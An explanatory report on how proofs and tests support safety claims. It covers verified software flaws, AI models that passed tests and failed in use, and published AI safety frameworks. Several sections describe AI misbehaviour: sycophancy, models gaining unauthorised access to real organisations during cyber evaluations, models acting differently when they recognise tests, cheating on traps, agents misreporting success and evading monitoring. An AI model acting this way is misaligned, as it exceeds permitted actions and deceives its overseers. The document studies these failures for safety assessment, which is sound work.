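Before a laptop sends private data over Wi-Fi, it exchanges a few messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford proved that this exchange, the WPA2 handshake, kept the key secret and confirmed that each device was talking to the right partner. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that attackers could still bypass the encryption on many devices.

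The proof covered how the devices agree on a key, but not when a device starts using that key or whether it might start using the same key again. Wi-Fi encryption is secure only if certain numbers never repeat while a key is in use, and starting again with the same key resets them. An attacker could exploit this without learning the key, so the theorem remained true. But users wanted private messages, which require more than a secret key.

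Manufacturers fixed the problem with software updates. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a new proof that included key installation and showed that the repaired protocol resists this kind of attack. The same general method could cover the missing step once the specification was more complete.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs one service on several computers so that the service can survive if one of them fails. The computers keep their copies of the data consistent by following a set of rules called a protocol, and programmers often make mistakes when they turn these rules into code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had written machine-checked proofs that their code followed the protocol.

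The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the mostly ordinary code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. They found none in the proved protocols, although they spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for such bugs.

Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about how computers behave. Verdi's developers had assumed that one read from a network connection would return a client's whole request. When a read returned only part of the request, the server crashed. Verdi also erased the old copy of its data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's servers could apply the same update twice if the network duplicated a message.

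One crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from proved code, but the proof did not cover memory use. A function that listed the updates another server had missed was logically correct, but it used more memory as the list grew and failed when the other server was more than 500,000 requests behind.

If a client gets no answer and repeats a request, the server should still carry it out only once. IronFleet's program did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. A bank that relied on that verification could have made the same payment twice.

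The worst fault in the tools could make verification meaningless. When the program that searched for IronFleet's proofs crashed, another tool misread the output and reported success, even for a program with a plainly false assertion. The version that users downloaded included incompatible files that caused this crash.

The developers confirmed the problems but disputed some of the conclusions. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as they had specified. IronFleet's developers already knew about the gap and said they had not meant to prove that the system carries out each request exactly once. Both are fair defences of the theorems, but neither supports a safety claim about the running service, because users get the network code along with the proved code.

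The study is also good evidence for proof. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs. They attribute the difference to redundancy. A proved component can lack a property its developers wanted only if the code is wrong and the specification or the verifier is also wrong in a way that hides the mistake.

But the comparison is rough. The unverified systems were far larger, and their bugs came from public reports, whereas the researchers themselves searched for bugs in the verified systems. They warn against comparing the totals. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a contribution to a safety engineers' email discussion, Jones (2017) objects that proof should be compared with other ways of checking software given the same resources. The study doesn't allow that comparison,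 but it does show that developers should test the connections around a proved component. Automated tests that the researchers wrote for this purpose detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Programmers can also introduce faults when they implement someone else's proved design. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes errors in programs based on Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. Antithesis sells software testing and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it also says that programmers who started without a formal specification would produce many orders of magnitude more bugs.

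### Proofs in exact arithmetic

A neural network verifier may report, for example, that changing the brightness of any pixels by less than 1% won't change an image classifier's answer. Some verifiers were supposed to settle such questions completely, but their proofs assumed that the network calculates with exact real numbers, while computers round most results to a limited number of digits.

In the 32-bit format that many networks use, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. If a computer calculates

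(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000,

it rounds the sum in brackets back to 100,000,000 and gets 0 instead of 1. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets the right answer. A proof in exact arithmetic treats the two calculations as identical. Errors in a real network are usually much smaller, but they can change the answer when two possible labels have almost equal scores.

In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT exploited these errors. They found images that a verifier had certified as safe from small changes, then changed them within the permitted range so that the running network gave a different answer. Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with a branch that the verifier's rounding concealed. The first attack needs an image very close to the limit, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors happen by accident. The second is more worrying for anyone who accepts a network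 from an untrusted supplier.

Programmers had known about rounding errors for decades, and some verifiers already allowed for them by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed range always contains the exact answer. Other developers have since made verifiers produce certificates that a separate program can check with exact fractions, which catches mistakes in the verifier's arithmetic.

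These repairs don't automatically cover the network in use. Attila Szász and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output, but the deployed network can still produce an output outside that bound because it rounds its numbers. The rounding errors can also vary between runs, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time. A proof about the deployed system has to allow for every order the hardware might use, or the developer has to fix the order. Engineers can solve this problem, but even a proof about a network's exact weights still relies on a model of the computer.

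### Where proof held

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. Its developers proved that the translated program behaves as the source program should. The proof assumes that their mathematical descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions are correct, and it originally didn't cover parts of the compiler, including some of the code that reads the source program.

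Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested this in a 2011 study. They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the compiled versions of a program gave different answers, at least one compiler had made a mistake. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the study covered 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert.

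The wrong translations by CompCert came from unproved parts or from an incomplete description of the processor's instructions. Yang and colleagues found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, which rearrange a program to make it faster. They found none in CompCert's middle stages, which had proofs. After CompCert's developers fixed the reported faults, further tests using about six years of processor time found no wrong translations. The tests covered only the kinds of program that the generator could produce, but the same tests had exposed errors in every other compiler.

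seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls which programs can use which parts of the memory. Its developers proved in 2009 that its C code follows its specification. For some processors, later proofs extended this to the machine instructions and showed that the kernel keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. In a US defence research project, an unmanned helicopter used seL4 to keep parts of its software separate. Professional attackers started with control of one part and could not break into the rest.

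The seL4 developers state in their published assumptions that the processor, the start-up code and some short pieces of code left out of the main proofs must work as described. They also assume that the system is configured correctly and that other devices can't write directly to protected memory. The proofs don't rule out timing leaks, where one program learns about another from how long operations take. The Meltdown and Spectre flaws, announced in 2018, let attackers extract secrets from many processors in roughly this way, so a correct kernel was not enough to prevent these attacks.

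Unlike a chatbot's developers, both teams could specify correct behaviour precisely, and the most important part of the environment was a processor with a published manual. Even so, weaknesses remained, and testers and attackers found them almost exactly where the teams had said the proof stopped. A buyer can use a list of those limits to decide where to look for problems.

### Sorting the failures by cause

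The failures have four main causes, and different checks can expose them.

| Cause | Examples | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input to a right theory | The earthquake source at Fukushima; Chubu's earthquake data | Repeat the calculation with every input that a credible expert defends, and let outsiders measure the inputs |
| Missing hazard | A sensor fault on the 737 MAX that set off MCAS and several alarms together | Simulate the original fault with everything it sets off |
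| Incomplete specification | The reuse of a Wi-Fi key; repeated requests in IronFleet | Break the program on purpose and see whether it still passes |
| Gap between proof and implementation | Verdi's network and disk code; rounding in neural networks | Test the boundary of the proof on the machine that will run the system |

Some cases fit more than one row. An earthquake off Fukushima was both a missing hazard and a wrong input, and Boeing's expectations of pilots were also a wrong input. Fonseca and colleagues tried the check in the third row with a tool that disabled random pieces of code. This kind of search can be slow. The tool took an average of 18 attempts to find a harmful change that still passed verification in one IronFleet function, and about 8,000 in another.

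In most of these cases the reasoning was valid and a premise was false. Two exceptions are the faulty tool in IronFleet and the published formula for safe following distances, which left out a condition. More powerful methods of proof would therefore have prevented few of the failures. A machine-checked proof that a 5.7 m wave could not reach the Fukushima buildings would have been correct, but it would not have helped because the actual wave was higher. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly found that aircraft accidents come from faulty requirements.

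Derivation still helped, because each false premise was specific enough to question. The engineers at Fukushima could rerun the same calculation with a different earthquake source and get a new flood height. If a company says only that its chatbot has done well in tests so far, a critic has no comparable number to change. But a derivation can't make anyone act on the new result. The company that ran Fukushima had a calculation showing that the site could flood nearly three years before it did.

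These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often derived safety claims fail. Investigators wrote thousands of pages about Fukushima, while few people outside Japan have heard that the same method worked at Onagawa. The cases also can't show which cause is most common, since a crash attracts more attention than a gap in a specification that nobody has exploited. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to list all the claims of a certain kind before knowing how they turned out, then follow them for years. Engineers can do something close to this for bridges by counting the ones still standing, but nobody has a similar record for proofs about AI systems.

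## Do tests predict behaviour in use? AI systems that passed and then failed

A developer who relies on tests assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the tests. If that assumption is wrong, the test results can be accurate and the safety claim still false, just as the wave calculation at Fukushima was correct but assumed the wrong earthquake. Hospitals, chatbot users and the owners of several computer networks have run into this problem with AI systems whose test results had given no cause for concern.

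### A sepsis warning in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

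In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model on about 38,000 stays in their own hospital and got 0.63. At the alert level they examined, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. The systematic review later combined several outside studies and got 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ran from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model worked well in some places and no better than guessing in others.

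*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons. One of the model's inputs was whether a patient had been given antibiotics. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well partly by flagging patients who were already being treated, for whom a warning is of little use. Epic had also compared the scores with a nonclinical definition of sepsis, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals. Epic's figures supported a claim about ranking patients at three sites under that definition, but the hospitals needed early warnings on their own wards.

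Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients, and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, starting when each one switched the new version on. They measured AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, so this time the developer's tests predicted the accuracy well. The old version, running silently in the background, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

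Even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms. Of every 1,000 Michigan patients in the analysis, about 41 had sepsis. At a threshold that caught 60% of them, the model also flagged 17% of the other patients. That makes about 25 correct alarms and 163 false ones, so only 13% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold copied from one hospital could work badly in another. The study left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available.

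By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still had the old one.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. It generally did well on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, though their concerns were more about tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.

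OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' unease. It finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI had inferred that an update people liked was good for them, and the way it had trained the model made this inference especially weak. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model in training. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then judged the model in the A/B test partly by the same kind of rating. A helpful model and a flattering one would both have passed, so passing was almost no evidence of which OpenAI had.

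OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's personality or honesty can now block a launch, even when the metrics are good. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it comes back, but catching a fault that nobody is testing for will still depend on someone taking a vague complaint seriously.

### A simulation with a real internet connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth incident and withdrew part of the July explanation.

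The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they try to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner had left the connection open. The models were also running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that come with Anthropic's products, which is normal in such tests.

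The false assumption was that the test was isolated and that a model could damage nothing outside it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. The isolation depended on ordinary network equipment, and somebody could have checked it before each run by trying to reach an outside website.

The incidents also exposed a weakness in the tests of the models themselves. Anthropic's pre-release audits had found milder forms of the same behaviour, but they "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". None of Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

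In July Anthropic had said, based on the models' written reasoning, that they apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. For the September assessment, its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

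The other models behaved differently. An internal research model identified its target as real and stopped, but it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company as real and proceeded on the assumption that it had permission. When researchers added clues that it did not have permission, it went ahead much less often.

A rate for this behaviour is hard to give, because it was rare mainly as a result of the situation being rare. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, in about 141,000 transcripts where it thought a model might have been able to reach the internet. But when its researchers simulated the situation Mythos 5 had faced, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

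Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in about 30% of runs. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because they did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which this time was true.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three original incidents. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

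Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access to the AI company Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. METR's August investigation reconstructed what the agents did, but its agreed scope left out how well OpenAI had investigated and what it planned to change, as Singh (2026) points out in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*.

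### Models that recognise tests

A language model can often detect that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In drug trials, researchers hide who gets the drug and who gets the placebo because patients and doctors would often know otherwise, but the drug itself acts the same way whether or not it is in a trial. Evaluation awareness is a separate problem from choosing the wrong test, because it can distort even a test that measures exactly the right behaviour.

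A similar problem arose with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas language models have picked up the ability to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used three measures of whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised that it was being tested. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete record of an interaction and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also counted how often the original model remarked in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, and how often it reasoned about the people or programs overseeing it.

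| What the researchers measured | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy, when asked, classifies the record as a test | About 100% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The separate copy seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its near-perfect score shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests when asked, but doesn't show that it always does so while working on them.

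Rates for other models depend heavily on the method. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported a rise from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models, according to the summary. According to Forkast, Apollo found in 2026 that an early version of GPT-5.5 mentioned alignment testing in 43% of samples, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the newer model may recognise tests just as often and mention them less.

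Anthropic tries to get round this by reading the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post, gives the latest figures. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, awareness of the test appeared to influence one of the model's choices, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, but *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a December news summary, gives no rate.

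### How much behaviour changes

If a chatbot passes 10,000 tests without a dangerous answer, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate. But suppose it recognised 99% of them as tests and would have behaved well on those however it behaves in real use. Then only the other 100 tests were informative, and the limit rises to 3 in 100. If recognising a test makes no difference to the chatbot's behaviour, the original limit stands. The recognition rate alone is therefore not enough to tell how misleading the tests are.

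*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a set of such traps, but apparently no less than they did in an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The researcher did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a good part of the model's apparent honesty came from spotting the traps.

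Hobbhahn writes in a summary that covert harmful behaviour increases when a model's awareness of the test is removed and decreases when awareness is added. OpenAI also accepts that awareness has influenced the results of some alignment tests.

But a model can also behave worse in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the safe choice less often in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model might continue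 despite a warning because it thinks the testers want to see persistence.

Because the direction of the error varies, a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin to every result. The Mythos 5 incident points to another danger. A model that thinks harm doesn't count in a simulation may do damage when it mistakes a real situation for a simulated one, and a model trained on artificial tasks has some reason to make that mistake.

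### Predicting rates from real conversations

One approach is to build tests from how people use a model. Williams and colleagues start with conversations from the model currently in use, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader identifies the bad replies, and the share that are bad becomes the forecast. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

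Using real prompts in the simulations removes much of the evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, although they had updated their method after the model's release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

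One forecast by Williams and colleagues was far too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The method was also no more accurate overall than a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for 8. Developers most need forecasts of these changes, so the result is more encouraging than the overall score suggests.

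Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers checked this by having GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. They estimate that a perfectly realistic simulation would have left errors of at most a factor of about 2.5, so engineering more realistic simulations should help.

Realistic tests are hardest to build for agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tools. At first, a judge comparing a real record with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

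A forecast can match the measured outcome and still be wrong, because the same error can affect both. If the grader misses half of the bad replies before release and half of them afterwards, the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. The method also can't detect the rarest harms. The GPT-5.4 study was designed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur at least three times in 100,000 replies, but one dangerous answer in a hundred million is a rate 3,000 times lower. The people who wrote the old messages also may not include a skilled attacker who starts using the system later.

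Developers can also build tests from past failures. OpenAI paused an internal release of a model for long tasks after several incidents and turned the incidents into tests. It reports that better performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Safety tests should predict behaviour in this way, though these tests covered failures the company already knew about.

### Outside testers and staged release

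Epic had studied its sepsis model at three sites, but outside researchers showed how much worse the model did elsewhere. Independent testers have less reason to stop at a flattering result, and they bring different patients, questions and definitions of failure. They can also measure behaviour in use directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, such as an agent claiming to have converted a set of tests after deleting one of them.

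Forecasting is harder for outsiders because real conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. That is useful for a rough comparison but not for a precise safety claim. Apollo's results show that models can also recognise tests run by independent evaluators.

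Another option is to release a system gradually. Suppose a company gives a new chatbot to a small group of users who together have a million conversations a day, and one conversation in 100,000 goes seriously wrong. About ten will go wrong on the first day, enough to notice if somebody is looking. The conversations are also real, so there is no artificial test for the model to detect.

The A/B test of GPT-4o was a staged release, and it failed because OpenAI was measuring users' approval. In a staged release, the first users also suffer whatever harm the tests missed. That may be acceptable for bad advice that the company can quickly correct, but not for help with a weapon.

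Hospitals can test a sepsis model more safely by running it silently for some months, recording its scores without showing them to doctors, and checking which patients develop sepsis. A chatbot company can't do quite the same, because it can't learn what a reader would have done or asked next from an answer that nobody reads.

### Reading the model's internal states

Developers can also look for awareness inside the network. At each step a language model's activity is a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. They can look for a direction in that space that separates tests from ordinary conversations, then remove that part of the activity and run the test again. If h is the activity and v is the direction, with length 1, one way to do this is to replace h with

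h − (h · v)v.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model keeps all of its activity except the part along v.

Anthropic ran a similar test on one of its Claude models. According to a passage from the system card that appears on Ivanov's page of short posts, weakening one such signal made the model mention testing less and misbehave moderately more. Other signals and random directions had much smaller effects, which suggests that the effect didn't come merely from disturbing the network. With the signal weakened, the model misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 normally did but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a test gives a developer a second, more pessimistic figure to compare with the ordinary test result.

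That figure may not be the true one, because the researchers may have removed only part of the model's awareness, or some of its general caution as well. In the assessment of the Mythos 5 incident, internal readings only weakly suggested that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Outsiders usually can't run such checks, because the checks require access to the network itself.

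In a post, cheema argues that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 leaves out the most useful number. The report gives the share of transcripts in which awareness of being tested influenced a choice, but little information on whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic says it wants Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. To check that, the company would have to publish how often the model misbehaves on the same tests with the awareness signal intact and with it suppressed.

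## What a rigorous safety framework must contain, and how published ones compare

Readers can easily overlook a missing number in a long safety report unless they already know what it should contain. Supporters of proof, testing and structured arguments would include different evidence, but they could agree on eight standards, because each guards against a failure that can invalidate a proof as easily as a test.

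### Eight standards

1. A complete claim names the system, the use, the harm, the rate and the confidence. Without all five, nobody can work out what would refute it. A phrase such as "acceptable risk" with no number attached usually means that part of the claim is missing.
2. Each assumption needs an observation that would show it to be false. The flood calculation for Fukushima was only as good as its earthquake source, and a test is only as good as its resemblance to real use. "Users will behave responsibly" fails this standard, because nobody has said what would count against it.
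3. A hazard analysis is necessary because proofs and tests cover only the harms somebody thought of. If the list of hazards matches the list of existing safeguards exactly, the authors probably started from the safeguards.
4. The evidence should grow with the severity of the harm. A company can correct a wrong refund later, but not an epidemic. A framework that asks for the same tests in both cases falls short.
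5. Somebody has to name the step from measurement to claim, such as why refusing 500 listed questions predicts refusing strangers' questions. The step is missing if a report goes straight from a score to a verdict.
6. Authors should record doubts and either answer them or accept them as remaining risks. Otherwise later reviewers can't tell a doubt that somebody resolved from one that nobody had. A report on a large language model with no open doubts is almost certainly incomplete.
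7. Independent checkers need to see the evidence and have nothing to lose by rejecting the claim, because authors miss their own mistakes. A review is weak if the company chose what the reviewers saw.
8. Monitoring in use needs a response fixed in advance. Assumptions can stop being true after release, and a company with paying customers will find reasons to wait. A promise to "take appropriate action" doesn't fix anything.

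One simple rule for how much evidence to require is to lower the tolerable error rate in proportion to the harm. Suppose a company accepts an error that hurts one person if it happens at most once in 10,000 uses. It should then accept an error that hurts 1,000 people only if it happens at most once in ten million uses. Under the 3/n rule, the number of clean tests needed rises from 30,000 to 30 million. A pandemic would require too many tests to run, so the framework has to ask for another kind of argument, such as showing that the design makes the harm impossible.

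### Navaie's code for safety research

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles for researchers. It asks them to:

- release their materials,
- report failures and conflicts of interest,
- match the strength of each claim to its evidence,
- get independent verification,
- preserve data and code,
- invite attacks on their results,
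- keep a register of uncertainties, and
- separate conjecture from fact.

Much of Navaie's code overlaps with the eight standards. For example, the register of uncertainties should include assumptions and the observations that would prove a claim wrong. Because the code governs research papers rather than products, it doesn't require monitoring after release or a full hazard analysis of a system in use. But it is stricter about unwelcome results. It would forbid a company from reporting one test while leaving out three that went badly, even though the company could meet all eight standards for the test it reports.

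The code's requirements increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an idea has to label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim used to justify deployment has to satisfy all eight principles. Navaie takes this graded approach from fields such as aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. He doesn't propose a numerical target for AI, which lacks the accident records, stable conditions and well-defined failures that would make such a target meaningful.

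Navaie examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. Nine discussed their limits or remaining risks. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but all four were about adversarial testing or robustness, where such results are the topic.

None of the ten papers had independent verification, but with so small a sample, the true rate could still be as high as 27.8% at 95% confidence. Navaie argues that this is enough to show independent verification isn't common, which is fair if the ten papers are typical. But one person scored them all, and only one paper was on robustness. Nine papers were counted as discussing their limits, but the bar was deliberately low, since any substantial limitations section was enough.

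Navaie also reports an agreement between raters of 0.79, from a separate exercise in which he scored eight influential papers against the code and a second person scored three of them. The two raters agreed on 20 of the 24 pairs of scores. The 0.79 is a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It suggests that two people can apply the scoring guide similarly, but it does not measure the reliability of the ten-paper pilot.

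The paper's account of that exercise is also inconsistent. The text reports scores near zero for independent verification in every group of papers, but the table gives three of the four groups between 0.75 and 1 out of 2. Only the principles of full reporting and uncertainty accounting scored zero throughout. In the code, the eighth principle is separating conjecture from fact, but in the scoring guide it is usefulness for decisions.

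### A rubric for grading company frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) provides seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators for judging the frameworks that companies publish. Graders mark a framework on each criterion from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The criteria cover the framework's effectiveness, the company's adherence to it, and the assurance it gives outsiders. Adherence is a useful addition to the eight standards because even an excellent framework only works if the company follows it.

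The paper suggests multiplying the scores for these three areas instead of averaging them. Suppose one company scores 0.9 for effectiveness, 0.9 for assurance and 0.1 for adherence, and another scores 0.6 for all three. The first company has a slightly higher average (0.63 against 0.60) but a much lower product (0.08 against 0.22). Multiplying is better because a high score in one area can't make up for a failure in another. The formula also multiplies each score by a weight to make some areas count more, but this doesn't affect the ranking because it changes every company's total by the same factor. Raising the scores for those areas to a higher power would make them count more.

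Alaga and colleagues expect the first version of any framework to be inadequate. They want governments, with help from academics and civil society, to judge whether frameworks are good enough, because companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

### Derived, measured or judged

A company could derive a capability threshold from a model of how harm happens, measure it with a test, or judge it from all the evidence. The main published frameworks rely on tests and judgement.

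| Threshold | How the company decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" in biology: meaningful help for a novice making a known threat | Test scores, then judgement | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" in self-improvement: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Measurement after the event, or earlier judgement that AI has become a superhuman researcher | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
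| Anthropic, April 2026: AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities | Mostly judgement | A published assessment of the risk; Anthropic may pause |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: a "critical capability level" | Early-warning tests, then judgement | Review of a safety case before release |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "indicative thresholds", test scores that OpenAI chooses in advance as signs of possible danger. An internal advisory group then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendation. This is sensible when the tests are crude, but it means that the thresholds alone don't determine what OpenAI decides.

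Other parts of the framework meet the standards better. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users might achieve. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI must work around the underperformance or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. The framework also requires a written report that lists the safeguards against each route to harm and describes the remaining risk.

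The weakest part of OpenAI's framework is its claim that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify what rate of harm or level of confidence would be sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, argues that without a stated level of assurance the framework isn't much of a commitment.

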